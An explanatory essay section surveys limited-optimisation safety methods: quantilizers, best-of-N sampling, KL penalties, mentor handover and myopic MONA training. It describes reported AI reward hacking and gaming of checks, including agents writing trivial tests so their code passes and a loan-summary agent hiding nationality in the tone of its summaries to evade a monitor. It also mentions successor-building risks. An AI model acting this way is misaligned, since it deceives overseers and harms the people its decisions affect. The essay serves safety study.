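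The limit also explains why the system picks at random instead of taking, say, the plan at the 99th percentile. All the hidden harm might lie in that plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that methods that maximise a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour can have the same weakness, because they may settle on a single action. The quantilizer is best for designers who don't know where the harm is. Designers who knew that the disasters lay in the top 0.01 per cent of plans could do better by excluding those plans.

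Satisficing, an older way to limit optimisation, means accepting any plan that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under the base distribution. That condition seems plausible for a system that imitates accountants, but less so for one that imitates AI engineers, whose work includes building optimisers. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its own limit when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

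### When catastrophe is more common than success

Suppose one base action in a million is catastrophic. At q = 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000. If people solve the task one time in a hundred, and the ranking puts their successes at the top, the quantilizer solves it every time. For a task like this, the design is both safe and useful.

Now suppose only one base action in ten million solves the task. To solve it reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in ten million. The upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is then 10, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

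More generally, let p be the chance of success under the base distribution and d the chance of disaster. The quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q, and the guarantee limits disaster to d/q. If A is the chance of success that would justify building the system and B is the highest tolerable chance of disaster, then q must be no more than p/A and no less than d/B. Some q satisfies both conditions only when

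d/p ≤ B/A.

The designers control q, but this condition doesn't depend on q. Settling for a lower chance of success doesn't help either. In the harder example, raising q to one in 100,000 gives a 1 per cent chance of solving the task and a limit of 10 per cent on catastrophe, so the limit is still ten times the chance of success. In the worst case, a quantilizer produces successes and catastrophes in the same proportion as the base distribution and leaves out most of the uneventful failures. If the quantilizer has to succeed reliably, the guarantee is informative only where success is more common than catastrophe in the base distribution.

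This condition is hard to meet for the tasks Yudkowsky has in mind. Even at the fifty per cent risk he would accept for a pivotal act, a reliable quantilizer would need a base distribution in which pivotal acts were twice as common as catastrophes, and there are too few examples of either to estimate the ratio.

An uninformative guarantee isn't evidence of danger, though. The limit allows for every catastrophic action ranking in the top fraction, and many wouldn't. A trader who crashes the market by mistyping an order probably loses money, so that action would rank low. The real risk may be far below the limit, but the designers would need some other reason to believe that.

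Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found a similar condition for agents that learn by trial and error. They imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A maximiser would stay in the shower. Their quantilizing agent explores first, then picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If a fraction ε of states give false readings, the best threshold is 1 − √ε, and the agent loses at most

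1 − (1 − √ε)²

of the highest possible reward. When 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, that is about 6 per cent, whereas a maximiser could lose almost everything. The result assumes that the robot can stay wherever it likes and that rewarding states are common. If corrupt states are as numerous as high-scoring ones, the bound is empty.

Everitt and colleagues also warn against picking at random among high-scoring policies. If a thousand policies lead to the shower and only a few earn reward legitimately, a random choice will usually lead to the shower. The choice therefore has to be among options that differ in where their reward comes from.

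### Chains of choices

The factor 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes every step of a longer task, the factors multiply, and a particular sequence of n actions can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. With ten choices at q = 0.1, that factor can reach ten billion, so a disastrous sequence that people would produce once in ten billion attempts could become certain.

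Taylor describes an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. The AI could write the code of a hostile AI through its trades, even if each trade is ordinary.

The factors don't multiply if the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate choices. A system that sorts unrelated letters does at most 1/q times the expected harm of the people it imitates, however many letters it sorts. But in a program of a thousand lines, the harm can come from how the lines combine, so a limit on each line offers little protection.

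Designers can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing the whole plan at once, but for long tasks this makes the system much less useful. Suppose the system must pick a hundred numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. Under a base distribution that picks every number at random, it earns 50 on average. A quantilizer that takes each number from the top eighth of its range earns about 94, but it can make some sequences 8¹⁰⁰ times as likely. One that picks a whole sequence from the top eighth of sequences makes no sequence more than 8 times as likely, but it earns only about 55, because few random sequences are much better than average.

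### When imitation is better

A quantilizer with q = 1 simply imitates people, and Carey asks when a smaller q is an improvement. In Carey's model, the true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part that the designers failed to write down. Human demonstrations lose an average of at most k on the hidden part. If the hidden part can only make things worse, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

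(average score of the top fraction q) − k/q,

and some setting of q gives the best guarantee of any strategy. Suppose that people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that k is 2:

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

The best setting here is 0.2. If k were 50, no quantilizer could guarantee a better result than imitation. The designers therefore need a reasonably good estimate of k, which is the average size of a loss they forgot to include in the score.

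The result changes if the hidden part can also make things better. Suppose that half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but the top-scoring fraction might come entirely from the costly half. Carey proved that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If only the losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, never from anything in between. An AI that acts freely in the world for years probably has large hidden effects in both directions, so Taylor's guarantee is better suited to narrower jobs, where an overlooked effect is more likely to do harm than good.

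Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a flawed score. A car that was supposed to reach a finishing line earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Maximisers exploited all three scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and the robot fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximisers in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

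Pinball was the only one of the three where the theory's guarantee applies, so these results don't follow the theory closely. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 learns from only about 38 of them.

Stuart Armstrong describes three ways in which a quantilizer can fail. If q is too large, most of the actions it keeps are mediocre, and if q is too small, all of them may be harmful. These two cases are the ends of the table above. The third failure occurs when the proxy is so bad that only harmful actions score well, in which case no value of q helps. Armstrong also considered a system that picks among all actions scoring within a few per cent of the maximum. It would choose fewer mediocre actions but be more likely to keep only harmful ones.

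His more promising suggestion is to arrange the task so that a safe solution is easy. An AI whose goal is to make one paperclip could have steel, simple machinery and a pair of robot arms within reach. Many safe plans would then score close to the maximum, which raises p without raising d. But people have to know a safe solution before they can lay out the tools for it, so this doesn't work for problems nobody knows how to solve.

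### Quantilizers built from language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry in the forum's guide to AI concepts, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The usual idea for building one uses a language model as the base distribution, since it has learned to produce the kinds of text people write. Developers could sample N plans from the model and keep the best, which is roughly the same as quantilizing with q = 1/N.

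The prompt alone weakens the guarantee. If a person would write a given prompt with probability one in a billion, asking a language model to continue from it can make some texts a billion times as likely as they are in human writing. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) concludes that a language model is a quantilizer with a very low q and a very weak guarantee.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) argues that a quantilizer built this way becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. A single sample is about as capable as a good person picked at random, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. With many samples, the best plan might come from the model's imitation of a biologist more brilliant than any alive, or from its imitation of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist, whose plan could score just as well.

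Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation. It adds log₂(1/q) bits of selection, about as much as a choice among 1/q options, but needs about 1/q samples. Ten bits require about a thousand samples and twenty bits about a million. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to spend their money on a larger model trained for longer, which is the objection of competitive insufficiency. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also predicts that the loss of performance would be too large.

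A commenter replied that nobody proposed quantilizers to make language models safer, and that they should be compared with systems that don't imitate people at all, such as a maximiser, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This is a fair account of the design's purpose. In the stock-market example, the maximiser was a hundred times as likely as the quantilizer to cause a crash. But on this account the design suits only tasks that people already manage fairly often, and Jermyn was asking about harder ones.

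The commenter was more worried that the base distribution might not be safe. Human writing includes fraud, propaganda and stories about murderous machines, and dividing by q makes any of these that score well more likely. The commenter also suggested that developers could avoid the computation that sampling requires by training a second model on the selected answers. That would work for one round, but each further round would multiply the allowed harm by another 1/q, as each step does in a chain of choices.

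### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper also proposes targeted impact, a way to get more benefit from a quantilizer without a matching increase in harm. According to MIRI, the designers require the quantilizer to have low impact only in a restricted domain that they specify. Jermyn could not see how this escapes the trade-off, because it seems to produce the same algorithm with the same condition.

If the algorithm is the same, the improvement has to come from the task. The bound is the most that harm can rise, but the actual rise may be much smaller. Suppose a quantilizer chooses among bridge designs, and dangerous designs are no more common among the cheapest than among the rest. With q = 0.01, it can make a very cheap design a hundred times as likely without changing the chance of a dangerous one. The trade-off disappears for this task because score and harm are unrelated.

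If the designers could be sure that the cheapest designs were no more likely to be dangerous than the others, they would hardly need a quantilizer, because a maximiser that always took the cheapest design would be just as safe. A quantilizer helps if they are wrong, for example because the cheapest designs save money by leaving out supports. The chance of choosing a dangerous design could then rise at most a hundredfold. That limit is tolerable if one design in a million is dangerous, but useless if one in fifty is.

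## Guarantees measured against a trusted policy

A quantilizer guarantees a limit on how much more likely an action becomes than it was under a policy people already trust. Developers of language models seldom build quantilizers, but two of their standard methods also start from a trusted model and limit how far optimisation moves away from it. The methods measure that distance differently, which matters a lot for rare disasters.

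### Best-of-N sampling and the KL penalty

Best-of-N sampling is the rough equivalent of a quantilizer mentioned earlier, which keeps the best of N samples. The samples come from a reference model, and a reward model (a network trained to estimate how good an answer is) scores them. An answer can't win unless it is drawn. If its probability in a single draw is p, its chance of appearing among N draws is

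1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np,

so the method makes no answer more than N times as likely. The same holds for any class of answers, such as all programs that contain a back door. If the reference model writes a back door once in a million programs, a thousand samples let one through at most once in a thousand.

The same limit applies to good answers, as it does with a quantilizer. On ordinary requests, though, most of the gain comes at small values of N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the highest-scoring of N answers outscores a fresh answer from the reference model with probability at most N/(N + 1), which is 90 per cent at N = 9.

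The usual alternative is to train the model itself, using reinforcement learning to maximise

expected score − β × KL,

where β is a weight and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model π and the reference model ρ:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/ρ(y)).

The logarithm measures how much more likely each answer y has become, and the sum gives the average in nats over the answers the trained model gives. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is meant to limit reward hacking.

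Limiting this average is much weaker than limiting every ratio, because the logarithm shrinks large increases. Making an answer a million times as likely adds less than 14 to the logarithm. In general, raising an event's probability from p to a costs

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) nats.

The table shows how likely each method could make an event whose base probability is one in a million, given the same total divergence.

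| Divergence | KL limit alone | Best-of-N | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.000006 | 0.000003 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.022 |

The best-of-N column uses Beirami and colleagues' result that the method's divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This bound reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 samples.

Training would use its divergence budget on a disaster only if the disaster scored well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how little divergence that might then require. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives some answer a score of a million, and the reference model produces that answer once in a trillion times. A policy that produced it once in 100,000 times would raise the average score by 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The paper proves that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not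 extremely rare, then for any average score and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence, while its answers are no better than the reference model's.

Current reward models seem to be safer than this, since the two that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. If a policy had produced their highest-scoring adversarial text 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the trusted policy would have risen by 13.35 nats and its average score by only 0.026. They also note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the problem.

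The penalty also limits capability. It grows without limit on words to which the reference model gives almost no probability, and *CARE-RFT* (2026) points out that new ways of reasoning may depend on such words. In its experiments, the penalty preserved factual accuracy, but models trained without it improved more on a mathematics test. *ARMOR* (2026) found that the penalty kept training stable only by holding the model so close to the reference that it couldn't explore. Yet a model could still collapse onto shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model sometimes used them. A KL penalty can therefore suppress new ideas while still allowing bad habits, because it measures how unusual an answer is rather than how harmful it is.

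For long answers, the two methods give similar results on average. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved this for a simplified language model, provided that N grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They proved only that the difference per token vanishes, so the methods could still differ on a rare disaster. At a divergence of 0.1 nats per token from the reference model, an answer of 1,000 tokens would need e^100 samples, or about 10^43. Training can move a model that far from its reference, but nobody could draw that many samples, so best-of-N is safer partly because it needs so many samples to move far.

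### When more samples make the answer worse

A limit on rare disasters doesn't ensure that the chosen answer is any good. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy by at most about

C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is the average factor by which the ideal policy makes its answers likelier than the reference model does, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers. More samples reduce the first term, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. They increase the second, because the search also finds more of the reward model's mistakes. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum is lowest at about 160 samples, where it is 0.19. At 10,000 samples it is 1, the whole scale. This is only an upper bound, but Huang and colleagues also proved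 that on some problems the loss really does keep growing with N.

The proposed remedy is pessimistic selection, which gives a high score less weight when the answer is unusual. The method chooses an answer at random, with probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the top answer. The loss is then at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example, however many samples the developers draw. No selection method can guarantee a much smaller loss with the same reward model.

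Both methods were tested on school mathematics problems with a small language model and 8,192 samples. With a weak reward model, best-of-N was 5.6 per cent less accurate than a single sample, whereas pessimistic selection was 0.9 per cent more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1 per cent and pessimistic selection by nearly as much, 12.4 per cent.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative and apply the pessimism to each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They trained it only on school mathematics but also tested it on hard reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

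| Test | Selection by | Best result at any N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| School mathematics | Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| School mathematics | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| Hard reasoning | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Hard reasoning | Reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Hard reasoning | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

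On the hard problems, picking the most typical answer worked better than any use of the reward model. This resembles Carey's finding that plain imitation can beat a quantilizer. It is also good evidence that loosening a limit does not always make a system more useful, though a wrong answer to a puzzle is a very mild failure.

The best degree of pessimism depends on the distribution of scores near the top. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that plain best-of-N works well when very high scores are rare, and that pessimism works better when they are common. Their method estimates which case applies to each prompt, and it outperformed every fixed strategy they tried. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), more samples can keep helping even with heavy tails if most of the extreme scores belong to correct answers.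 A proof checker comes close to meeting this condition, since only valid proofs pass. The case for drawing many samples is much weaker where nobody can check the top answers.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

All these limits are relative to the reference model, which is usually an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an excellent imitator may be a poor reference. In a situation unlike any in the imitator's data, the data can't rule out that people would start following some simple rule, so a careful imitator gives that rule a small probability even if no person would ever follow it. An optimiser can wait for such a situation and then adopt the rule.

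They prove that an agent can get nearly the maximum reward this way for a divergence no larger than roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the new situation and one technical quantity. The agent incurs this divergence only once, so if the descriptions take 30 bits, it totals about 21 nats over the agent's whole life. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A limit on probability ratios would constrain the agent better. The imitator gives a 30-bit rule a probability of about one in a billion, so a quantilizer that chose its whole life's policy at once with q = 0.001 would adopt the rule at most one time in a million.

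In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. The untrained version of the same model played the student and also served as the reference. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which was scored as neutral, and staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. A language model used to compare the transcripts rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat one 85 per cent of the time. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this.

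Cohen and colleagues suggest using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates assigns to that action. If one model assigns 20 per cent and another assigns zero, the action gets zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking for help. An agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real people, as long as the correct model is among the plausible ones. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. They hope for decently superhuman results from this design but say they have "no roadmap to A+ performance".

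### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give the optimiser more freedom. Their agent can hand control to one or more mentors, which are trusted policies followed by people or other AI systems. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward, without having to stay close to what a mentor would do.

Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's designers have it treat a reward of −L as possible, where L might be a million. If p is the probability it gives to a permanent fall to −L, the most it can expect from carrying on is

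1 − (L + 1)p.

A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value drops to −1 or lower. With L at a million, this happens by the time p, the probability the agent assigns to the theory that everything is about to go wrong, reaches about two in a million. In familiar situations, long experience of good rewards keeps p very low. After something unprecedented, the agent can't rule out that theory, so p rises. The agent therefore avoids causing unprecedented events, because it has little to gain and a great deal to lose.

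Mentors also take over at random for short periods, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. That may take a long time. In the schedule used in their proof, a mentor period starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the periods slowly lengthen. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be acting about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, 26 per cent after a billion and 4 per cent after a trillion. A practical agent might use a faster schedule, but that schedule would need its own proof.

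The safety theorem is about simple events, which a short program can recognise from the record of what the agent has done and observed. If the shortest such program has K bits and

L ≥ 2^(K + c),

where c is a constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. If L is a thousand times this minimum, mentors must have triggered the event at least 36 times first. The theorem covers the agent's whole history, so it doesn't weaken with every step as a quantilizer's guarantee can. But each extra bit in the description doubles the L that designers need. It also doubles the proof's upper limit on how often the agent may have to hand over for safety.

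This refutes the safety-capability dilemma in one idealised case. If a mentor can do a useful job without causing a disaster, the agent can learn to do it as well, and it avoids simple disasters as reliably as the mentor does. It eventually needs very little of the mentor's time, which is a good answer to the complaint that human oversight makes safe systems too expensive.

The agent may be no help with jobs that no mentor can do. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so if success is a simple event that no mentor can bring about, the safety theorem rules it out along with the disasters. Burning all the world's GPUs is probably such an event. The agent might still do familiar jobs better than any mentor, and more capable mentors would let it do more. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using AI systems as mentors if formal verification can establish that they are safe, but designers would then have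 to solve the same problem for the mentor that they had hoped to avoid with the agent.

Limiting the guarantee to simple events also leaves a large gap. A short program might detect that the agent has deleted every file on a server, but detecting that it has gradually misled its users might take a program nearly as complex as human judgement. A larger L covers more complex harms, but it also makes the agent hand over in more harmless situations. Even reaching a round number of steps, such as a million, could trigger a handover, because it is a simple event that has never happened before.

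Nobody can run the agent as defined, because it weighs every environment that a computer could simulate. A version protected only against events that a program can recognise quickly would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the design, but say only experiments can show whether it can be both safe and useful on real tasks. Like a low-impact agent, this one might also build a successor without the same limits, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

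## Myopic agents: systems trained only on the next step

The designers of a myopic agent limit how far ahead training gives it a reason to plan, but they don't require it to stay close to a trusted policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches long plans by passing later rewards back to earlier actions. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected discounted sum of present and later rewards. A chess program gets no reward for giving up a pawn on move 10, but if the sacrifice helps it win on move 40, training makes the sacrifice more likely. The method is powerful because nobody has to understand why the sacrifice works, but for the same reason an agent can learn a way of cheating that nobody understands.

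Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step hacking takes at least two actions that work only together, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught. It is usually harder to detect, because each action may look innocent and early actions can corrupt the evidence people use to judge later ones.

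Their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), removes the incentive for multi-step hacking by dropping every later reward from the sum. On its own, this would produce a chess program that never gives up a pawn. So an overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, forecasts how much each action will help with the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

r(s, a) + F(s, a),

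where r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and F is the overseer's forecast. It can still learn the sacrifice, provided the overseer sees the point of it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove how MONA changes an agent's incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards that action. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and the rewards in all of them count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but their rewards don't count towards it, so the agent has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval of the current step.

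A myopic agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and an agent might acquire other goals.

If F is the exact value of continuing in the best possible way, MONA produces the best possible agent. If F is the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, which plain imitation can't. Suppose the expert's usual move leads to a total of 5, but a different move followed by the expert's usual play would lead to 8. An agent trained on accurate forecasts of these totals would choose the different move.

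### Tests that are too easy and summaries that are slanted

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, then wrote code and earned reward according to how many of those tests the code passed. A second Gemini model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers trained the agent on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation.

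Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, but the code passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the step with 0.1 either way.

After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent scored higher on the agents' own tests but lower on tests that the researchers had held back. The more limited agent was more useful here, which contradicts the assumption that loosening a limit makes an agent more useful.

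However, MONA did not reward the agent for thorough tests. The agent presumably wrote them because Gemini already tended to, so the experiment is better evidence that MONA preserves good behaviour than that it creates it. The agent could also still hack its reward within a single step. It sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, although a penalty for long programs meant this brought no net gain in reward.

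The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. Gemini summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

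The ordinary agent achieved a nearly perfect score, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh teacher's income barely exceeded her expenses, the agent wrote favorably about her low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote a warning that she had very little disposable income. Switching nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not change the MONA agent's score of about 0.4.

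In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think Gemini had learned to avoid the subject before the experiment. An agent may therefore conceal its reasoning even when nobody has trained it against a monitor.

A lender who compared the two agents only by their accuracy would choose the one that discriminates. MONA will nearly always look worse on the reward that developers measure, because ordinary training maximises that reward and MONA doesn't. Its advantage shows up only in a separate evaluation that developers trust and have not used for training. For tasks without such an evaluation, the competitive objection is hard to answer, since developers would see MONA's lower reward but not its advantage.

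Developers also can't improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of Gemini, let the copy make the decision and used its score as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would favour the right nationality, and the hacking returned. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the slant would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

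### How far ahead an agent can safely look

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the limit and observed how the agent's behaviour changed. An agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a box falling in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes into the hole and earn twice the reward.

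The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count in training. A horizon of 1 step is MONA, and a horizon of 50 steps, the full episode, is ordinary reinforcement learning. They took the overseer's forecasts from a policy that delivered one box as intended, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With noisy forecasts, agents with a short horizon often failed at the task. As the horizon grew, they began to deliver one box as intended, and at still longer horizons they blocked the camera. The horizons in between were both safe and useful, and a better overseer widened this range. When the forecasts were exact, the range began at a single step, because the overseer had done all the planning. More noise raised the shortest useful horizon, but even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without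 hacking. A very bad overseer also reduced safety, since one-step agents avoided hacking better with no forecasts than with extremely noisy ones.

The upper end of the range depended on how hard it was to cheat. In another version, the boxes were translucent and the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could safely be. So a workable setting exists if doing the job with the overseer's help requires the agent to look ahead fewer steps than cheating does. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so developers would have to guess cautiously.

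Looking further ahead does not always earn an agent more reward. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a one-step agent ends up with 91 points and a two-step agent with −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent takes the first path because 1 is more than −1, while the two-step agent takes the second because its first two rewards total 9 rather than −9. A short-sighted agent could reach a long-term reward hack by accident in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer no general proof that a shorter horizon is safer, though they think an accidental hack is much less likely than a planned one.

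### Move 37 and the cost of an overseer

In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of their second game helped it win, but the move looked like a blunder to top players, and people understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve with MONA, because an overseer would have seen no reason to approve it.

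They consider this a reasonable sacrifice for very capable systems. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is a proxy, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may not be able to tell which. This uncertainty creates the tradeoff they describe between novel excellence and evidence of safety.

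MONA still allows strategies the overseer could not have thought of. In their post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could invent a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. For example, it might propose a drug that no chemist would have tried and describe the mechanism. Its makers would then only have to follow the reasoning, which partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that a decisive system must work out things its makers could not. But an agent that can argue for its actions also has more ways to mislead the overseer in a single step.

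Good overseers may also use a lot of compute. A commenter on the post imagined training a computer-using agent whose actions took about ten tokens each, with three AI models debating every action for 10,000 tokens. The overseers would produce a thousand times as much text as the agent. The reply was that overseeing a weak agent wouldn't require a debate, and that one step could cover perhaps a hundred such actions. If the overseers held the same debate once per step, they would produce only ten times as much text as the agent.

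However, longer steps leave more room for single-step hacking. Each step must be small enough that the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it and that the overseer can judge it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could severely constrain strongly superhuman agents, which might do a great deal in one step.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents much harder to train without making them clearly safer. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can base the reward on the reply, but a myopic agent's supervisor has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Training AlphaGo this way would have required somebody to understand the advantages of each move before the program learned them, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

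Ngo also pointed out that designers can convert any forecast F into an ordinary reward that leads to the same best behaviour. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the converted reward is

F(s, a) − γ max F(s′, b),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An agent that plans ahead adds the value of its next state, which is γ max F(s′, b), and is left with F(s, a). It therefore ranks its actions exactly as the myopic agent does. The myopic agent may also have to think far ahead to work out which action the supervisor will rate highest, so myopic training need not produce myopic thinking.

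The mathematics is right, but designers who could make this conversion would already have F and could use it directly. Nor does the mathematics show that ordinary training is equally safe with the rewards developers normally use. In the coding and loan experiments, the two agents received identical feedback, but only the one trained on later rewards learned multi-step hacks.

Ngo's argument about manipulation is a version of the safety-capability dilemma. Imagine an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda, so the supervisor would read it, be swayed and reward the paragraph. A vague prediction would be safe, but a supervisor limited to vague predictions couldn't train an agent to build a rocket, because the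 supervisor would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Ngo concluded that predictions good enough to make an agent competitive would also be good enough to let it manipulate the supervisor.

Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. But he argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe worth pursuing, whereas a small error in approval seldom does. For example, a person watching the boat in the racing game would not have approved of it going in circles. Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices a bad action can also penalise it in ordinary training.

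Shah also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps because it would consist of several AI systems debating each other. He and Ngo agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether such an overseer could judge actions without predicting their outcomes, and they left the question unresolved. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, proposed training the agent only to imitate its overseer, so that nobody judges the agent's actions by their consequences. Ngo called this a reasonable point but doubted that imitation would be competitive.

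The MONA experiments give each side some support. Hacking returned when a copy of Gemini played out the loan decision, much as Ngo's supervisor is influenced by its own detailed forecast. But a crude check that tests were correct was enough to train a useful programmer, even though the checker never predicted the code. These tasks had only two steps, and Ngo's argument is still strong for a rocket, whose success depends on details settled months earlier.

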